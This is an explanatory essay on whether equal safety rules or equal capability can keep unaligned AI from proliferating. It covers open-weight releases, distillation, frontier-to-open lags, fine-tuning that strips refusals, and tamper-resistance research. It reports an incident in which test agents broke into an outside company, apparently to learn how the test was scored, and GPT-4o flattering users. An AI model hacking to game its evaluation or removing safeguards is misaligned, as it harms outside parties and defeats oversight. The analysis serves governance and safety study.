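# Whether a level playing field can prevent unaligned AI from being available to anyone

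## What the question asks

AI governance is the study and practice of deciding who may build and use AI systems, and on what terms. One dispute in the field is whether a "level playing field" can prevent anyone from getting unaligned AI, meaning AI that isn't reliably held to any acceptable limits. A "level playing field" can mean either that every developer follows the same safety rules or that everyone has AI of about the same strength.

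There is a fairly simple argument that neither arrangement can prevent unaligned AI from becoming available to anyone. Capable AI spreads, people who have a copy can remove its restraints, and one willing or careless developer is enough for copies to get out. If the argument is right, governments and companies can delay this outcome, perhaps usefully, but cannot fully prevent it.

### Models, weights and access

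An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on an enormous number of examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage of training that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference, and a single run costs a tiny fraction of that amount. The developer pays for training once, and the resulting weights are a file that can be copied like any other.

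The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time. Their developers add safeguards to stop a model from causing serious harm or helping someone else cause it. Some safeguards are built into the weights by further training the model to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model, by filtering its inputs and outputs and monitoring what users do.

This matters because people use models in two main ways. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and users send requests to them. The provider can watch for abuse and, as *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* stresses, can block a user altogether. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them on their own machine, without the provider's filters or monitoring. The only safeguards left are the refusals trained into the weights, and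 the user can alter the weights.

Nor can the developer take it back. Bengio and colleagues note that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers publish code and models, can remove a model from their pages, which puts off casual users but does nothing about copies that people have already stored elsewhere. (Open-weight is a narrower term than open source. Most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training code to themselves.)

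The distinction between hosted and open-weight models is a bit less clear than this suggests. Some providers let customers retrain a hosted model without giving them the weights. A hosted model's weights could also be stolen, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

### Three things people call unaligned AI

Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be the developers, the users, particular communities or society as a whole. Whether a system counts as aligned can therefore depend on which humans one picks. A model that walks a criminal through an attack on a hospital's computers does what that user intends, but it counts as unaligned because no acceptable limit binds it. The word "unaligned" covers at least three different kinds of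 system.

*A model that obeys any user.* Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with hacking, then publishes the weights. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in his August 2026 essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* that anybody in the world can then download the weights and retrain the model to hack. The retrained model follows whoever runs it and needs no sinister aims of its own.

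"Unaligned AI" can mean a model that someone has deliberately given harmful goals. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that alignment should mean reliable and reasonable compliance with a written specification. That leaves open who writes the specification, and Barak accepts that somebody could write one of the form "do maximum harm". He doubts that such a system would doom humanity, because he thinks the damage depends on how strong it is relative to other systems.

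"Unaligned AI" can mean a model that pursues goals nobody chose. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test of hacking ability had broken into Hugging Face, a real company outside the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the incident did not involve open weights.

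The argument about spread is strongest for models that obey any user. One person with a downloaded model can remove its refusals, and plenty of people would want to, for reasons that range from curiosity to fraud. Someone with the same access could also give a model deliberately harmful goals, so the argument still applies there, but far fewer people want the harm itself.

The question is a poor fit for AI with goals nobody chose. OpenAI itself held the models that broke into Hugging Face, and keeping weights secret does not fix a fault that develops inside the company that keeps them. Open release may add to this problem, though. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while retraining it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change.

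### Available to whom

"Anyone" covers actors with very different amounts of money and skill, so it helps to distinguish between a state, a funded group, a person who rents servers, and a person with a home computer.

A state can pay for its own training run or try to steal a model that somebody else has trained. Bengio and colleagues report research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A funded group, such as a large company, is limited mostly by cost. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, put the cost of training at "$100m or so" and observed that even the smallest company on the Fortune Global 2000 list could afford it. The cost of training a leading system has risen since then. A group with a few million dollars has never been able to afford it, so it depends on weights that somebody else has trained, though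 it can afford to adapt them.

The person who rents servers needs only published or leaked weights and a cloud account. The person at home also needs the weights, along with a computer that has enough memory to hold them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte of memory, and an ordinary home computer has a small fraction of that. Özcan and colleagues found that among the ten most downloaded open-weight text generators on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. A home computer can run the small ones but generally not the strongest.

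Publishing a model's weights immediately lets anyone who can rent a server run it. Before that, only the developer and anyone who has stolen the weights have them. Similar capabilities take longer to reach home computers, because small models must first become able to do what large ones did earlier. Alexander notes that people with an open-weight model can use it but can't improve on it the way a frontier laboratory can.

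### Two kinds of level playing field

In debates about regulation, a level playing field usually means that the same safety requirements bind every developer, so nobody gains by cutting corners. Anthropic (2025) used the phrase this way when it endorsed SB 53, a California bill on powerful AI systems. The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework, report on their risk assessments before deploying powerful new models, and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Anthropic worried that without such a law, companies would face growing incentives to scale back safety and disclosure in order to compete. A press release from the California State Senate likewise presents the bill as turning voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field". However, SB 53 exempts startups and smaller companies, and which models it covers depends on the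 computing power used to train them.

The other sense is equal capability, where everyone has AI of about the same strength, so nobody faces a much better-equipped opponent. OpenAI's founders defended a version of this idea in 2015. It is also a central argument of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others signed. The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and answer the attacks.

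These two kinds of fairness can conflict. In 2023, Howard examined a proposal along the lines of requiring every developer to obtain a licence, on identical terms, before building a frontier model. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, any more than they can for a computer or a pen. A developer who must give such a guarantee can only keep the model in-house and offer the public a narrow, controlled service. Every company has then followed the same rule, but the staff of a few companies can use much more powerful models than anyone else. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a related complaint that domestic rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones. Barak, in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), accepts that some safety restrictions are needed but worries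 about measures that would reserve advanced AI for a "blessed few".

If developers equalise capability by publishing weights, the rules that bind them no longer control what happens to the model. The signatories of the Nvidia letter concede that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

How sharp the conflict is depends on what the equal rule requires. A duty to publish a safety framework, as in SB 53, does not in itself stop anyone from releasing weights. In July 2026 Anthropic asked for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and said it was not seeking a ban on open weights. That proposal could still keep strong open-weight models off the market, depending on what counts as passing. If a model had to stay safe after a hostile user had retrained it, open-weight developers would find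 it much harder to pass than developers of hosted models.

### The argument in steps

Pieces of the argument have been around for years. Howard was already writing in 2023 that the proliferation of models is "impossible to control", and he took this as a reason for openness. Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, starts from much the same facts and expects them to prove unsustainable in the long run. Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

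1. Capabilities spread. What only frontier models can do today, models from other developers will be able to do later.
2. Whoever holds a model's weights can undo its alignment.
3. Among many developers with a given capability, at least one will eventually release the weights or lose them.
4. No authority can enforce restrictions on all of these developers.
5. Therefore unaligned AI of any given capability becomes available to anyone after some delay.

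Each premise has some initial support. On the spread of capabilities, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, unsettled Silicon Valley by approaching the performance of the best US models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On release, Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to publish. They also doubt that licence terms restrain users much, citing allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition. After a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide, The Next Web concluded that, in general, restricting one capable model takes it away from people who follow the rules but doesn't eliminate the capability.

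Without premise 2, the argument would show only that capable AI becomes widely available, which many people would welcome. Premise 3 is needed because capable models could otherwise multiply while all staying on guarded servers. The argument's main support is that restrictions have to work on every developer, year after year, while a single release is enough to defeat them because nobody can recall the copies.

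The wording is weak in two places. "Any given capability" is a bold phrase, since all the evidence comes from capabilities that have already spread. That evidence is a weaker guide to a future in which only one or two developers can afford training, or in which a single developer pulls far ahead. "After some delay" is so vague that a wait of fifty years would satisfy it, so the conclusion is of little practical use until somebody says how long the delay is likely to be.

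The lag for a capability is the time between its first appearance at the frontier and its first appearance in an open-weight model. The argument requires this lag to be finite for every capability, but not zero, so it does not imply that frontier AI becomes available to anyone at once. Alexander puts the current lag at about six months, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months for hacking ability. People who download the best open-weight model therefore get roughly what the leading laboratories had half a year earlier. That gives them a good deal of power, but not equal capability as long as the frontier keeps moving and those laboratories have something newer.

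## How capabilities spread from leading developers to everyone else

The first premise of the argument is that other developers' models will eventually do what only frontier models can do today. This could happen in four main ways. Better training methods reduce the computing that a capability requires, and better chips make that computing cheaper. A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), or somebody can steal or leak the stronger model's weights.

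### Better algorithms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. Algorithmic progress reduces the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates of this reduction ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. At a factor of 3, a developer who needs 90,000 chips for a training run this year would need 30,000 next year to train an equally good model in the same time.

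If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a hundredfold reduction takes log 100 ÷ log r years. That is 4.2 years at 3 times a year, 2.6 years at 6, 1.7 years at 16 and 1.1 years at 60. Although the estimated yearly rates differ by a factor of 20, the resulting times differ by less than a factor of 4. For a system that costs a few hundred million dollars to train, a hundredfold reduction would cut the cost to a few million. A modestly funded group could then train an equally capable system without obtaining anyone else's weights.

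Moving training from a data centre to a single chip takes longer. Barnett says training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Reducing that from 100,000 GPUs to one would take about 10.5 years at the slowest rate and 2.8 years at the fastest, assuming the rate holds that long.

The estimates differ partly because researchers hold different things fixed. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a study by Brown and Hernandez, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, fell 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. For language models, it cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, or grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Their 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 5.3 to 13 months, which corresponds to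 a yearly factor between 1.9 and 4.8.

Neither of these is anywhere near 60. A few choices of method could push an estimate up, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) has evidence on several of them. The estimate depends heavily on the test used. When developers trained small models on the outputs of a stronger one, the compute saving was several-fold on a set of science questions and more than a hundredfold on a set of maths problems. Scale also matters, because some inventions save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. So does the period covered, because the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gave a much bigger boost than most inventions do. The figures of 3 and 60 are probably not rival measurements of a single quantity.

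An efficiency gain reaches other developers only if they learn how it works. Epoch AI gives two examples of developers catching up quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less training compute. Even a developer who understood a new method immediately would still need time for a new training run, perhaps three months, which helps explain why some lag remains.

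### Cheaper hardware

The cost of training depends on the price of compute as well as the amount. Kembery cites a projection from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. If better algorithms account for a factor of 2.7 a year, cheaper computing contributes a factor of only about 1.5, so on these figures algorithms matter more. Kembery extrapolates from this trend that in 2029 somebody could train a model as good as the best one from 2024 for about the price of a family car.

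Better hardware also lets people run stronger models at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer GPU match frontier performance within a year. But the largest open-weight models are still too big for home hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (Forkast, 2026), and the analyst firm RedMonk considers it impractical to run locally, according to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* on the Japanese technology site @IT.

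Falling costs bring dangerous AI capabilities within reach of more people, including malicious ones, but they also help the leading developers, whose larger budgets let them reach new capabilities first. Pilz, Heim and Brown analysed both effects, and Kembery uses their term "access effect" for the first.

Suppose a leader can buy 100 units of compute, a small laboratory can buy one, and better methods triple what each unit can do every year. After 4.2 years the small laboratory can match what the leader had at the start. But the leader's 100 units can now do what 10,000 could at the start, so the leader still has a hundredfold advantage. Premise 1 can therefore hold for each capability even if smaller developers never catch up with the leader.

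### Learning from a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. The developer only needs to be able to use the strong model, not to have its weights. Keeping a model on guarded servers therefore doesn't prevent distillation, although the provider can look for suspicious accounts and cut them off.

Distillation needs little text by the standards of AI training. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, into smaller ones. R1 uses 37 billion of its weights at a time and scored 79.8% on AIME, a difficult maths competition. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, one with 7 billion scored 55.5%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. On an easier set of maths problems, the 7-billion model scored less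 than five percentage points below R1. Small models seem to keep narrow skills better than broad ones, which is somewhat reassuring about what will run on a home computer.

Anthropic has accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling from its Claude models. Epoch AI, which reports the accusation, estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, far more than the R1 experiments needed. Google has made a similar complaint. According to Fast Company Middle East, one actor allegedly prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to work out what makes it so capable. In late July 2026 the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation by Chinese companies and hinted at sanctions, @IT reports.

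Even if all the accusations are true, distillation probably doesn't fully explain how other developers are catching up. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it makes training several times more efficient, which would only partly offset a compute disadvantage of about ten times. Reasoning ability also seems to require a model to learn from its own trial and error on a large scale, which a developer has to pay for separately. And distillation can't begin until someone else has built a stronger model.

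### Theft and leaks

Of these routes, only stealing weights could bring the lag to zero, because the thief gets the frontier model itself, perhaps before its developer has released it. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. A thief who stole a closed model of similar size would also not have to pay for training and could run the model on a few GPUs.

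Theft has not visibly contributed to the spread of capabilities so far, though a victim might not notice a theft or might choose not to disclose it. A state that stole a frontier model would also have good reason to keep it secret, because the state would lose its advantage by sharing it. If the state kept the model secret, only one more government would have access to it.

A leak from an employee or business partner could be worse in this respect if that person wanted to publish the weights or lost control of them. Barnett points out that even if the holders of a dangerous model deleted every copy, governments might never be able to verify it.

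### How long the lag is

People usually measure the lag as the time since frontier models first reached the level of today's best open-weight model. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is how long open models will take to reach today's frontier. It is more relevant to the argument, but it is a forecast, and the two gaps differ whenever one side speeds up.

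Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured the backward-looking gap with an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers found the latest date on which the best model in existence was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To allow for uncertainty, they repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the index. They counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

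The average lag was four months by a lenient standard, under which an open model could lose 19 comparisons out of 20 and still count as level. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, at levels ranging from a technically minded novice to an expert with ten years' experience. It also had them attack simulated networks, including one 32-step attack that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

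GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on the long attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier of hacking when it came out, so AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and they lack active defenders.

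Several other measurements can be compared with these. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in July 2026, two months after its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, which Digital Watch covered in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Two newer measurements are in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Alexander Barry, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by Raschka (2026).

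| Source and date | Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | Average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Digital Watch on CAISI, May 2026 | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
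| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Open-weight models generally | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Earlier frontier scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Earlier frontier scores | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

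These figures show no clear trend, partly because the tests differ, but the lag has shrunk over a longer period. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks. AISI's internal tests found a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025.

AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will replicate the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3, an early test of this, fell well short. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the latest frontier models. Forkast reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, compared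 with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for US frontier models. A gap in scores can't be converted directly into months of lag, and a large gap can close quickly if other developers learn the leaders' methods.

For many purposes, whether an open model is good enough for a particular job matters more than how far it trails the leading models. RedMonk uses the Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as a rough mark of when AI became much more useful. According to @IT, RedMonk judges that open-weight models reached that level by April 2026, or July at the latest. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for. A criminal who needs a certain level of hacking skill presumably doesn't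 care that a better model exists, unless the defenders are using it.

### Whether benchmarks flatter open models

Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, so private tests are a useful check. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, had described the model's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that it could not have seen in training.

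These tests differ in difficulty as well as secrecy. All the models in CAISI's comparison scored above 90% on GPQA Diamond, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. ExploitBench is public, yet GLM-5.2 scored only 21.4% on it in CAISI's July assessment, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Some of the apparent advantage that public tests give weaker models may come from the tests being easy rather than from the models being tuned to them.

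*How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks more broadly and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also notes a problem with this comparison: people who run private tests often send their questions to outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the data, and those companies may run the models badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled, and it checked the setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. The PortBench gap was still large, so bad hosting seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

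If the factor of two is right, Epoch AI's four-month lag becomes about eight months. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them, which is a smaller bias in the other direction. Eight months is still a short wait, so the correction barely weakens premise 1, though it matters more to anyone who hopes to use the lag to prepare.

### Whether the lag could widen

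The main reason to expect a wider lag is that the leading developers have more money. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. US companies are now building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said that the gap between US and Chinese AI may be growing. Epoch AI thinks that clever methods, copying and distillation together probably can't make up for having a tenth as much compute.

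Yet the lag has stayed fairly steady for several years, as Scott Alexander also observes. Epoch AI tentatively attributes this to the overall compute gap, which hasn't changed much either. If that is right, the lag may not stay steady in a period when the leaders' spending grows faster than everyone else's.

AI that speeds up AI research could also widen the lag, because the leaders can run more copies of better models. Kembery describes a possible opposing "slipstream effect", in which frontier models discover more efficient methods that reduce the compute everyone else needs. Which effect is stronger depends a lot on whether the leaders can keep those methods to themselves.

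Leaders could also withhold their best models. This would deprive other developers of answers to train on, and might leave them unaware that a capability was possible. It would also make the published measurements less informative, since Epoch AI's index can only include models with enough public test results. The gap between the best model inside a company and the best open one may already be larger than any figure in the table. Open-weight developers can hold back their models too. RedMonk finds that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally grown, increasingly for commercial reasons.

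The cost of running a model might also keep a dangerous capability out of reach of most people who have the weights, because reasoning models can do more when they run for longer, and each use might need a lot of computing. Current prices suggest the opposite. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in the attack, but on short tasks that both it and Opus 4.5 solved every time, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

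A wider lag would not by itself refute premise 1, because a fixed capability can keep getting cheaper while the frontier moves further away. It would count more strongly against the premise if progress outside the leading companies nearly stopped. That could happen if most efficiency gains came from experiments that only the leaders could afford, and the leaders kept the results secret for many years. Epoch AI thinks the best-funded companies have made many of the most important discoveries. But other developers quickly imitated reasoning models, which suggests that such secrets are hard to keep once a company sells the product, and a company that never sells it needs another way to pay for the data centres.

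## What open-weight release does to a model's alignment

The second premise of the argument is that anyone who has a model's weights can undo its alignment. The evidence for this is very strong when alignment means that the model tends to refuse harmful requests, but weaker when the model never learned the dangerous subject. Several research groups are trying to build models of the second kind.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

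The provider of a hosted model can monitor requests, block users, and check who its customers are. If the model turns out to be faulty, the provider can patch or withdraw it.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference between hosted and open-weight models with two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, and people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If a similar fault had turned up in it, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch.

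A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, who usually doesn't know who has a copy. Developers can publish filters alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that users can trivially turn them off. Researchers are developing ways to hide identifying marks in a model's weights, or to tell from the weights alone which earlier model it was derived from. These methods might eventually show where a dangerous model came from, but they wouldn't delete it.

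Hosted models aren't secure either, because people regularly find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. But a provider that notices a jailbreak can block it for everyone, while a jailbreak that works on a downloaded copy will always work on that copy. The copy also becomes easier to attack as methods improve, because it stays the same after release.

A developer can postpone the irreversible step of publishing a model's weights by first offering the model to a small group or as a hosted service. Other arrangements prevent users from ever holding a complete working model. The developer might keep some of the model's layers on its own servers, but Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions, at least in small models, and the constant traffic between user and server slows everything down. The developer could also publish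 the weights in encrypted form, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

### How easily refusals come off

Developers mostly teach a model to refuse requests late in training, after it has learned most of what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues' explanation that this late training, called fine-tuning, is fragile because it typically adds a minimal "wrapper" around the model's abilities and leaves the abilities in place. A little more fine-tuning can then make those abilities usable again.

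Researchers often measure how well a safeguard holds by counting the training steps (updates of the weights) needed to undo it. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of steps have consistently been enough to undo the best safety training. OpenAI's researchers tried to undo the safety training of their own model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0%, while it kept its scores on tests such as GPQA.

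The cost of an attack depends on the model and the safeguard. Casper and colleagues say that even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs, or roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. The model they attacked has 6.9 billion weights. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many, so retraining it would need much more hardware and probably a fair amount of skill.

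Most users don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because they can download a version that someone competent has already retrained. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards. They also note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

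So for refusals, premise 2 is about as secure as an empirical claim of this kind can be. Retraining can quickly remove a model's refusals, but adding knowledge the model lacks requires suitable training material and more computing.

### Training models to resist tampering

One response is to keep the usual training data but add a training stage meant to make harmful abilities hard to recover. A well-known method is circuit breaking, in which the developer collects harmful and harmless examples, then trains the model so that its internal activity is scrambled on the harmful examples but unchanged on the harmless ones. The model should then be unable to answer coherently on the harmful subject, even if someone bypasses its refusals.

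Developers often report that their defences against retraining withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps of retraining at most. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Retraining can also remove a model's protection by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained a circuit-broken model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats, the protection quickly stopped working. A company that adapts a protected model to its own documents could therefore remove the protection without knowing it.

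This suggests that these methods mostly hide knowledge instead of removing it. Casper and colleagues also point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so the realistic aim is to make the process sufficiently onerous. Even with a perfect defence, an attacker would still have a capable general model and could teach it whatever is missing.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

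*Deep Ignorance* tested whether a developer could get closer to that limit by keeping dangerous material out of the model's training data. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

Their filter first used a simple program to flag documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, which an AI model had compiled from about 24,000 relevant papers. A small classifier then selected which flagged documents to discard. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model. The researchers also tried a cruder version without the classifier, which discarded every flagged document, or about one in twelve of all documents.

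To measure what the models knew, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Someone could get 46% right by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% by guessing randomly. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and added a harder format in which the model couldn't compare the options.

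In the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, more than ten times as much as the models with protections added after training. Retraining on Wikipedia text had no effect on them.

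This is a counterexample to a strong reading of premise 2, but a limited one. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied documents. The researchers add that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it too, so the model may not be adding much. The models were also small and deliberately not competitive, and the questions tested factual knowledge, not the ability to guide someone through laboratory work.

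The researchers also ran all the attacks themselves. Outside tests have shown that earlier claims of tamper resistance were overstated, so the figure of 10,000 steps warrants some caution until others have tried to beat it.

Teaching the model false biology on top of the filtering produced no convincing improvement and often increased the model's scores on the dangerous material, perhaps because the fake documents still made it more familiar with the subject.

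OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. OpenAI filtered the training data for hazardous biological knowledge and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini. Halving the text from some datasets is much milder than removing a subject, so this result may not conflict with the earlier one. Casper and colleagues think success depends on details of the filtering, which developers rarely publish.

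Filtering also works much better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that it works for whole scientific fields but not for simple tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests. Whether it would work for hacking is an open question, because hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming and computer defense. A model that had never seen a security flaw would be bad at helping programmers, and few developers would want to sell one. Filtering could therefore keep some biological knowledge out of open-weight models and still do little about hacking.

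### Removable modules

Developers have a commercial reason not to filter, because virologists and security engineers want the knowledge that filtering removes. A newer method could let a developer keep that knowledge in its hosted model and leave it out of the published one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds small groups of extra weights, called modules, to a model, one for each sensitive subject. For example, training steers what the model learns about virology into the virology module. Deleting that module afterwards should remove most of that knowledge.

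The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights, trained on general text plus material on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting the module for a subject worked nearly as well as never training on that subject, and the removal held up well against malicious retraining. By contrast, when an "unlearning" method was applied to a finished model, retraining easily restored almost all of the knowledge the method was supposed to remove.

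The method also still isolated dangerous knowledge when the researchers removed the subject labels from half of the training data. It did so better than filtering, presumably because a filter lets unlabelled material through. This matters because no company could correctly label everything in a real training set.

They repeated the work with models of 50 million to 5 billion weights and found that removal worked better in larger models, relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A very large model with its virology module deleted might therefore be better at virology than a small model trained on it. The researchers haven't yet worked out how to train these models to follow instructions, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the project, has not used the method in its production models.

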